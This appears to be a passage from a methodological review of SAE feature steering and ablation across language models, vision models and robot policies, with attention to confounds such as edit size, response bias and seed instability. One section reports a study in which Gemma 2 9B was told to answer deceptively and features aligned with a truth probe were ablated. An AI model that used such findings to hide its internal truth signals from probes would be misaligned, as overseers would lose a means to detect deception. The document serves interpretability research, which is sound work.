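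A feature in Gemma 2 2B gives cleaner evidence. At a strength of −200, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, and the share written as "we" rose from 6% to 100%. Lexical diversity stayed at 0.98. Every answer used "we" and most still had a disclaimer, so the new voice mostly appeared alongside disclaimers rather than replacing them. The partial fall in disclaimers at a negative strength also fits the feature's label, so the label is more incomplete than wrong.

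These strengths are probably far beyond anything the features reach naturally. In Qwen, the vectors at the steered layer have an average length of about 1,577, so a strength of 1,000 is a very large change. The study's top-ranked feature averaged only about 12 higher in introspective answers than in practical instructions, although its activation may peak much higher at single tokens. For a gated paired test, the most relevant column of the grid is the one with the strength closest to the feature's natural activation.

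### Suppressing three features together

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen next steered the Qwen disclaimer feature together with two others, one for the philosophy of mind and one for wonder at the cosmos. The model could still write a soup recipe or explain how to change a tyre when steered against any one of these features at −500. Steering against all three at that strength produced text laid out like a recipe but with meaningless codes in place of content, including the ingredient line "Tomato Vc. 100+".

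The sum of the three directions is 1.91 times as long as one of them, so the joint edit is nearly twice as large as a single-feature edit at the same strength. Single-feature and random edits at −1000 served as controls to separate the effect of combining the directions from the effect of a larger edit. All three kinds of edit distorted the activity about equally, making the vectors 1.5 to 1.6 times their usual length and giving them a cosine similarity of 0.64 with the originals.

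| Edit in Qwen | Answers with placeholder codes | Answers flagged as broken by standard rules | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features at −500 | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Philosophy feature at −1000 | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions at −1000 | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |

Distortion alone does not explain the codes. Most of the six cases under random directions were false alarms, such as the ordinary abbreviation "(FY)". Five other sets of three features, matched for combined length, produced no codes in 360 answers. But those sets and the random directions did a lot of other damage, so the original three features are special in the kind of damage they do. The evidence for even this difference comes from only seven answers to three prompts.

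The other two models gave mixed results. In Gemma, steering three features together broke 58% of answers to practical questions, compared with 1.7% for random directions of equal size. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering three features together broke 21%, steering a single feature at matched size broke 12.5%, and random directions broke none. The difference between 21% and 12.5% could easily be chance, so much of the joint effect in Llama may come from the size of the intervention rather than from combining features.

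Ungated steering cannot establish Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's conclusion that the three Qwen features are jointly necessary for writing meaningful text. Their experiment pushed the model's activations far in the opposite direction from the features, rather than just removing the features' contribution, and it did so even on tokens where the features were inactive. Ablating all three features together would test necessity directly. This might change almost nothing when the model writes a recipe, because they selected the features for being more active in introspective answers than in practical ones.

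### Damage that standard checks miss

The standard rules in these tables flag an answer as broken if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word at least six times in a row, or contains a run of at least 21 identical characters. They don't catch text that repeats whole phrases. When the three Qwen features were steered together at +500, the rules flagged no answers to practical questions, but lexical diversity had fallen to 0.35 and every answer failed the stricter check for repeated phrases and too little variety in wording.

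Another common check is to measure how improbable the steered text is under the original model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that this can favour broken text, because repetition is easier to predict than a fluent but unexpected style. One feature passed their automatic screen with text that had commas between nearly every word. The text's average improbability per token (negative log-probability) was only 1.3 times that of normal text, while the contemplative answers scored 6.8 times normal and failed. Perplexity has the same problem, so the fluency scores in the comparison of gates are more convincing alongside the judge model's preferences than alone.

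Lexical diversity can also miss damage. With one of the unrelated sets of three features, it was 1.17 times normal, but the standard rules flagged 54% of the answers. The checks therefore work best together, preferably with people reading a sample of the text.

Benchmarks can reveal whether steering damages other abilities. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose steering strengths that kept losses on three benchmarks within a set limit, then tested the same edits on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the edits still changed the intended behaviour and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% with a limit of three points. Even edits that met the limit could damage abilities the three benchmarks didn't cover.

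### A push towards one answer

Tests that score a choice between two answers avoid most problems with text quality, but they can mistake a general preference for one answer for something more specific. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They had a linear probe that could read from the model's activity whether a statement was true. They then looked for SAE features that were closely aligned with the probe and that, according to the gradient, also affected the margin between "True" and "False". On 800 statements, ablating 16 such features together had this effect:

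| Answer before ablation | Changed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| True | 86 | 624 |
| False | 4 | 86 |

The size of the edit does not explain these changes. The 16 features most closely aligned with the probe accounted for more than twice as much of the activation vector's length, yet ablating them changed only about half as many answers. Ablating sets of 16 random features, most of them probably inactive, changed about 1% of answers. The model also still answered "True" or "False" every time, which Tiwari and colleagues count as full coherence, but a model that answered "False" to everything would also meet that standard.

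The counts of 86 and 4 make the imbalance look larger than it is, because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements. Of the "True" answers, 12% changed, compared with 4% of the "False" ones. Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so roughly 74 of the 90 changed answers went from right to wrong and 16 went from wrong to right.

Tiwari and colleagues state that the ablation didn't make the model honest. They propose that these features carry evidence that a statement is true, so removing them makes "False" more likely. But features that merely make the word "True" more likely would also produce mostly one-sided changes when removed. The result could also be mistaken for control over deception. The model had been told to answer falsely, so the fall in accuracy means that its compliance with that instruction rose from 59.7% to 67.0%.

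Signal detection theory separates a general push from a better ability to tell cases apart. Let *H* be the share of "yes" answers when yes is right, *F* the share when no is right, and *z* the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Sensitivity *d*′ and criterion *c* are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

A higher *d*′ means the model separates the two kinds of case better, and a higher *c* means it is more reluctant to say yes. Here is an invented example with equal numbers of both kinds, in which an edit pushes the model more and more towards yes:

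| | *H* | *F* | Accuracy | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 40% | 10% | 65% | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Moderate push | 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Strong push | 90% | 60% | 65% | 1.03 | −0.77 |

Accuracy rises and then falls, although the model never gets better or worse at telling the cases apart.

Real interventions show the same pattern. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, trained models to imitate steered copies of themselves that were more likely to act, for example by calling a tool. This moved the criterion without a significant change in sensitivity. Accuracy rose where a model had originally acted too rarely and fell where it had acted too often. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), steering a model towards fear made it more likely to rate buildings as unsafe. Its sensitivity (*d*′) fell from 1.52 to 1.03, but its overall score (macro-F1) rose by 0.174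 because 37 of the 65 test cases were unsafe and the unsteered model had rarely rated buildings as unsafe.

A change in criterion can come from a different standard of evidence or from a bias towards one word. Dong and colleagues separate these by also asking reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "No" means act. Of the 16 models they tested this way, four had seemed reluctant to act mainly because they were biased towards answering "No". The other 12 were still reluctant after the researchers corrected for that bias.

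Another control is to relabel the answers, which tests whether steering favours a meaning or a letter. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built steering vectors from questions in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then kept the vectors fixed and changed the labels so that A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal". Steering still moved the margin by 3.00 towards the letters it had originally favoured, and by −0.33 towards the intended meanings. On another dataset the effect mostly followed the meaning, so researchers need to run this control on each task. Tiwari and colleagues could do so by letting A stand for "True" on half the statements and for "False" on the rest. If their features carry evidence about truth, ablation should favour whichever letter means false.

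A gate makes this problem harder to spot because it can make a general push towards yes look like a gain in sensitivity. Suppose the moderate push in the example above acts only on prompts where yes is the right answer. *H* rises to 70% while *F* stays at 10%, so *d*′ rises from 1.03 to 1.81. All the extra discrimination comes from the gate, much as it did for the style direction in Gemma. Prompts that open the gate when the right answer is no would reveal this, because the edit would push them towards yes too.

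## Whether the effect holds across contexts, dictionaries and tasks

Passing every control with one set of prompts, one SAE and one measure of the behaviour is not enough to show that a feature controls the behaviour in general. Several studies have repeated an intervention after changing the prompts, the SAE, the task or the model, and the effect often changed too.

### The same feature in many contexts

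Hoang and colleagues ablated single features in Gemma 2 2B, each in up to 64 contexts, and compared how the logits changed. For a context *c*, let Δ_c be the list of changes in all the model's logits when the feature is removed. Their main measure is the average similarity between these lists over the *n* contexts:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{c \neq c'} \cos(\Delta_c, \Delta_{c'})$$

*C* is 1 if the ablation always raises and lowers the same tokens in the same proportions, and close to 0 if the changes have nothing in common. When *C* was low, they looked for looser patterns, such as changes that differ between contexts but all lie within the same few dimensions.

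They compared features for facts with features for operations. The fact features came from a task about which country a city is in. The operation features came from tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, where the right answer depends on what the prompt contains. They used three types of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested sets of features of increasing size.

| Features | Tested | One shared direction | A few shared dimensions |
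|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 |
| Facts, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 424 |
| Facts, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 530 |
| Operations, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 |

(The 239 counts a feature again for each task that uses it.) Nearly all the other features showed no clear pattern.

These numbers are weaker evidence against single-feature claims than they look, because a feature can control a behaviour without changing the logits in the same direction in every context. Suppose a copying feature is active in two prompts, where the right answers are "apple" and "car", and ablating it lowers only the right answer's logit, by 2 in each prompt. The two changes affect different tokens, so their cosine is 0. But the margin between the right answer and a wrong one falls by 2 both times, so the effect on copying is the same in both prompts.

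Hoang and colleagues also showed that the operation features matter as sets. In a task where the prompt assigns labels to groups of words, ablating nine TopK features at the last token cut accuracy from 100% to 18%. Ablating sets of nine other features with similar activations left accuracy at 94% on average.

The variation among the fact features is harder to explain away, since removing a feature for France should lower the logit of "France" in any context. However, the selection method kept 12,900 ReLU features, about a fifth of that SAE, for one relation between cities and countries, and many of them probably have little to do with that relation. The measure also doesn't account for effect size, so a context where the ablation barely changes the logits counts as much as one where it changes the answer. Repeating the analysis on only the features that strongly affect the country's logit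 would be more informative.

The best approach for a gated paired test is to define the margin by role, as the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's, and to report how much the effect varies between pairs. An average drop of 1 logit could come from a drop of about 1 in every pair, or from a drop of 3 in half the pairs and a rise of 1 in the rest. Only the first result would justify expecting the same effect on a new prompt.

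Researchers might also be able to identify unstable features in advance. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses information from the SAE to forecast how stable a feature's steering effect will be across contexts. The study cannot isolate the contribution of SAE type because the SAE types partly vary with the models.

### Removing several features together

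The effect of a feature also depends on which other features are present. Ma and colleagues, who removed random subsets of the 16 most active features at a token, measured this dependence directly. Let *g*(*S*) be the model's response when the features in the set *S* stay in place and the rest of the 16 are gone. The best additive prediction, *a*(*S*), is a constant plus one fixed number for each feature in *S*. The additivity residual is the share of the variation that this prediction misses:

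$$R = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(g(S) - a(S))^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(g(S))}$$

It is 0 if the effects add exactly. For a case where they don't, suppose that two features carry the same information and that either one is enough to raise the margin from 0 to 1:

| Features kept | Neither | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual margin | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best additive prediction | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

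Ablating either feature alone from the intact model has no effect, but ablating both lowers the margin by 1. The additive prediction assigns each feature an effect of 0.5 because it averages over cases where the other feature is present or absent. The prediction is off by 0.25 in every case, which gives a residual of one third.

In the main result, the additive prediction ranked new subsets of features almost correctly across 18 combinations of model and behaviour, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding a term for every pair of features raised the correlation to 0.996. But the individual effects in this prediction come from many random subsets, which lack half of the 16 features on average. Effects measured by ablating one feature at a time from the intact model might predict the combinations less well, especially where several features share information, as they may in the GPT-2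 name task.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether SAE features are better units than arbitrary ones. They replaced the 16 features' contributions with 16 random mixtures of them that had the same total. The residual was lower for the real features in all 18 combinations. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it was 2.2% for the features and 12.0% for the mixtures. Part of this gap may be an artefact. Removing some of the mixtures can make a feature's strength negative or higher than it was originally, and the model may respond less regularly to these unusual values. Still, the result is some evidence that the SAE divides the activity in a way that suits the later layers.

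Steering effects combined much less predictably. When Ma and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with combinations of 16 published features and measured the response on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, the additive prediction left 64% of the variation unexplained. Its rank correlation with the measured response was 0.59, which rose to 0.78 when pairs of features were included. Knowing what each feature does alone therefore gives only a rough idea of what several do together.

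Features for a language can also reinforce one another. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that ablating several French features together in Gemma 2 2B affected the model's predictions of French text more than the separate effects would suggest. Other languages showed no such extra effect. The placeholder text that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen produced by steering against three features at once may also have depended on the combination.

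Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, found that a suppressed behaviour can return even while the feature stays clamped. A strong ablation effect therefore does not show that the feature is necessary for the behaviour.

### The same layer with another SAE

An SAE's dictionary is its set of decoder directions. Training SAEs on the same layer of the same model with different random seeds produces different dictionaries. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compared such SAEs for language models including Gemma 3 and Llama. Only 1.1 to 3.9% of features had a unique match in the SAE trained from another seed, with a match defined as a cosine of at least 0.7 between the two directions. The range includes models with some weights pruned, but the rates for intact models were also low. Delisle and Tan found counterparts for roughly half of randomly chosen features in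 other models, so the share depends heavily on the SAE and the matching rule.

Two features with similar directions can still fire on different tokens, so similar directions don't guarantee similar effects. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared the effects directly in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. These models divide an image into patches and turn each patch into a vector, much as a language model turns each token into a vector.

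In each setting, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds on one layer and sampled 128 features from each. A matching algorithm paired every feature with one counterpart in each of the other SAEs, making the paired directions as similar as possible overall. Li then ablated the feature, separately ablated its counterpart, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output, δ and δ′, on 500 images that the SAEs had not been trained on:

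$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the original change. For example, a counterpart just passes if ablating it has the same effect at half the strength.

| Vision model and layer | Features in the SAE | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 |
|---|---|---|
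| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,038 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) |

Pairs are unlikely to pass the test by chance. None of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting when the second SAE had random decoder directions, and none of 4,608 passed when Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches.

Each of the last three rows differs from the first in one way. Halving the number of features raised the pass rate considerably, moving to an earlier layer lowered it, and switching to SigLIP made almost no difference. A larger SAE may have more ways to divide up the same activity, so two training runs are less likely to arrive at the same features. The earlier layer has more layers after it, which could magnify small differences, but its SAEs also had fewer close matches to begin with. Li used the setting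 in the first row to design the test, so that row's pass rate is less independent than the others.

Even fewer features pass if their counterparts in all four other SAEs must also pass. In the last three settings, 50, 211 and 368 of the 640 features sampled per setting met this requirement, respectively.

Li also found a cheap way to predict the outcome without running the later layers. It compares what the two features add to the activity at the SAE's own layer:

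$$\epsilon_{\text{layer}} = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Here *c* is the cosine between the two decoder directions, ρ measures how closely the two features' activations agree across tokens, and *r* is the size of the counterpart's activations relative to the original's. For any *r*, the error is at least 1 − (*c*ρ)², so an error of at most 0.25 requires *c*ρ to be at least about 0.87. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* counted a cosine of 0.7 or more as a match, but at 0.7 the error is at least 0.51 even if the two features' activations are perfectly proportional. Some of the few matches in that study would therefore probably fail a test of effects.

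With a limit of 0.25, this rule mispredicted 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each of the last three settings. One of these mistakes also appeared on a fresh set of images. That pair had an error of 0.18 at the SAE's layer but 0.45 at the output, so a small difference between two edits can grow in later layers. The rule is useful for screening pairs, but the ablation is still needed when the final effect matters.

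Li tested whether a feature with no good counterpart in a second SAE corresponds to several features there, by fitting a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features to the original feature's contribution. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 poorly matched pairs, of which at most 11 passed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that features that do not recur across seeds still reflect low-dimensional structure that does. The two findings are compatible, because two groups of features can cover the same dimensions while firing on different tokens. In that case, no fixed weighted sum of one group reproduces a feature in the other.

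The same study found that features that recur across seeds carry most of the information relevant to the model's predictions, while the others have little effect individually and tend to respond to rare surface patterns in the text. A feature chosen for its large effect on a margin may therefore replicate more often than the randomly sampled features in Li's experiment.

If a feature has no counterpart in a second SAE, its measured effect is still real, because removing that direction from the model still moves the margin. But it becomes doubtful that the feature is a component of the model rather than a product of one training run. To check, an experimenter can find the closest match in a second SAE and repeat the gated paired test, gating on the match's own activation. The two shifts in the margin should be similar. The second SAE should ideally be of the same type, since *Are Single-Token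 Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* found large differences between SAE families even on the same model.

### Producing French and understanding it

Even a replicated effect can be described too broadly. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (ICML 2026) reports that ablating a single French feature in Gemma 3 suppressed the model's production of French but left intact its ability to understand French and its general reasoning, as measured by MMLU. This result fits the claim that the feature controls whether the model writes in French, but not the broader claim that it controls the model's French in general.

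The margin has to distinguish producing French from understanding it. On the prompt "The French word for 'dog' is", the margin between "chien" and "dog" tests production, while on "The English word for 'chien' is", the margin between "dog" and "cat" tests comprehension. An ablation could reverse the first margin and leave the second unchanged, so an experimenter who ran only one of these tests might wrongly generalise to French as a whole.

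Some common measures don't separate a model's ability to understand a language from its tendency to write in it. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* ablated the two features most specific to a language and found that the model became much worse at predicting text in that language, with much less effect on other languages. But to predict the next word of a French text, a model must both understand the preceding words and tend to continue in French, so losing either would make its predictions worse.

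The intact comprehension is evidence of specificity only if the French feature fires when the model reads French, not just when it is about to write French. The same condition applies to MMLU, because its questions are in English and may seldom activate a French feature.

Other experiments on a Gemma 3 model suggest that SAE features do not always determine the choice of language. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) took sentences that Gemma 3 4B translated well between one pair of languages and poorly between another. They ran the prompt that had produced the poor translation and, one layer at a time, replaced the vector at its last token with the vector from the successful prompt.

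When the successful prompt asked for English, this replacement began to switch the output to English around layers 15 to 17. A vector from a prompt about an unrelated sentence worked just as well. So did adding the average difference between the two kinds of prompt, which suggests that a single direction carries the switch to English. Information about the content appeared one layer later. On a multiple-choice reading test, vectors from a successful prompt about the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Vectors from other questions left accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing.

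No set of SAE features reproduced the switch to English. Features clearly represented a later distinction between related target languages, but editing them at the last token did not change the output language. The SAE's reconstruction error could contain part of the English direction, and the model could have used the language distinction at other tokens. Even so, a result for one language feature may not hold for another in a related model.

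A claim that a feature controls a language ability needs to specify the language, whether the model is reading or writing it, and the kind of prompt. It is best to choose these before the test, because naming the behaviour after whichever ability changed would use the same results to form the claim and to test it.

### Single features in robot policies

The choice of behaviour matters even more when the output is a long series of actions. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablated single features in OpenVLA and π0.5, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In π0.5, one part processes images and language, and another, the action expert, produces the movements.

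They looked for features whose activation changed at key moments in a movement, such as when the gripper opened. For comparison, they also ablated features with high average activation around those moments and features chosen at random. The table shows how often the simulated robot completed its task.

| Part of the model | No edit | Features that change at key moments | Highly active features | Random features |
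|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, image and language part, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, the size of the edit probably does not explain the drop. Ablating the highly active features should make a larger edit than ablating the ones that change at key moments, yet it did much less harm.

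In π0.5, the result depends on where the feature is. Success stayed close to normal after edits to the image and language part but collapsed after edits to the action expert, so testing only one part would give a misleading picture of the whole model. Jin and colleagues suggest that the action expert is so sensitive because its activity directly produces the movements, while the image and language part influences them only indirectly.

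The two models also differ in how well their SAEs preserve behaviour. Replacing the activity in layer 31 of OpenVLA with the SAE's reconstruction reduced success from 68.0% to 34.8%, even though the SAE accounted for 99.5% of the variance. In π0.5, success stayed above 95% at every layer tested. The ablations add the reconstruction error back, so this loss is not part of their effect. But OpenVLA's features still omit information the robot needs, so differences between the models' results may come partly from their SAEs.

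None of these drops in success shows that a feature controls a particular event. In both OpenVLA and the action expert, ablating a feature reduced success almost equally on the tasks it was meant to affect and on others. The features may support movement in general, and a robot can fail a task for many reasons.

Jin and colleagues therefore also measured a narrower outcome, how high the robot lifted a bowl before putting it down. Multiplying the activation of one feature in the action expert by 1.5 raised the average lift by 6.1 cm on one task, and doing the same with a different feature raised it by 7.2 cm on another. The robot completed the task in all 30 trials with the first feature and all 20 with the second. This is much closer to control than making the task fail, because one aspect of the movement changed and the rest still worked. However, the two features stood out among six tested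 on each task, and one of them came from the random sample. New trials with both features chosen in advance would show whether the extra height is reliable.
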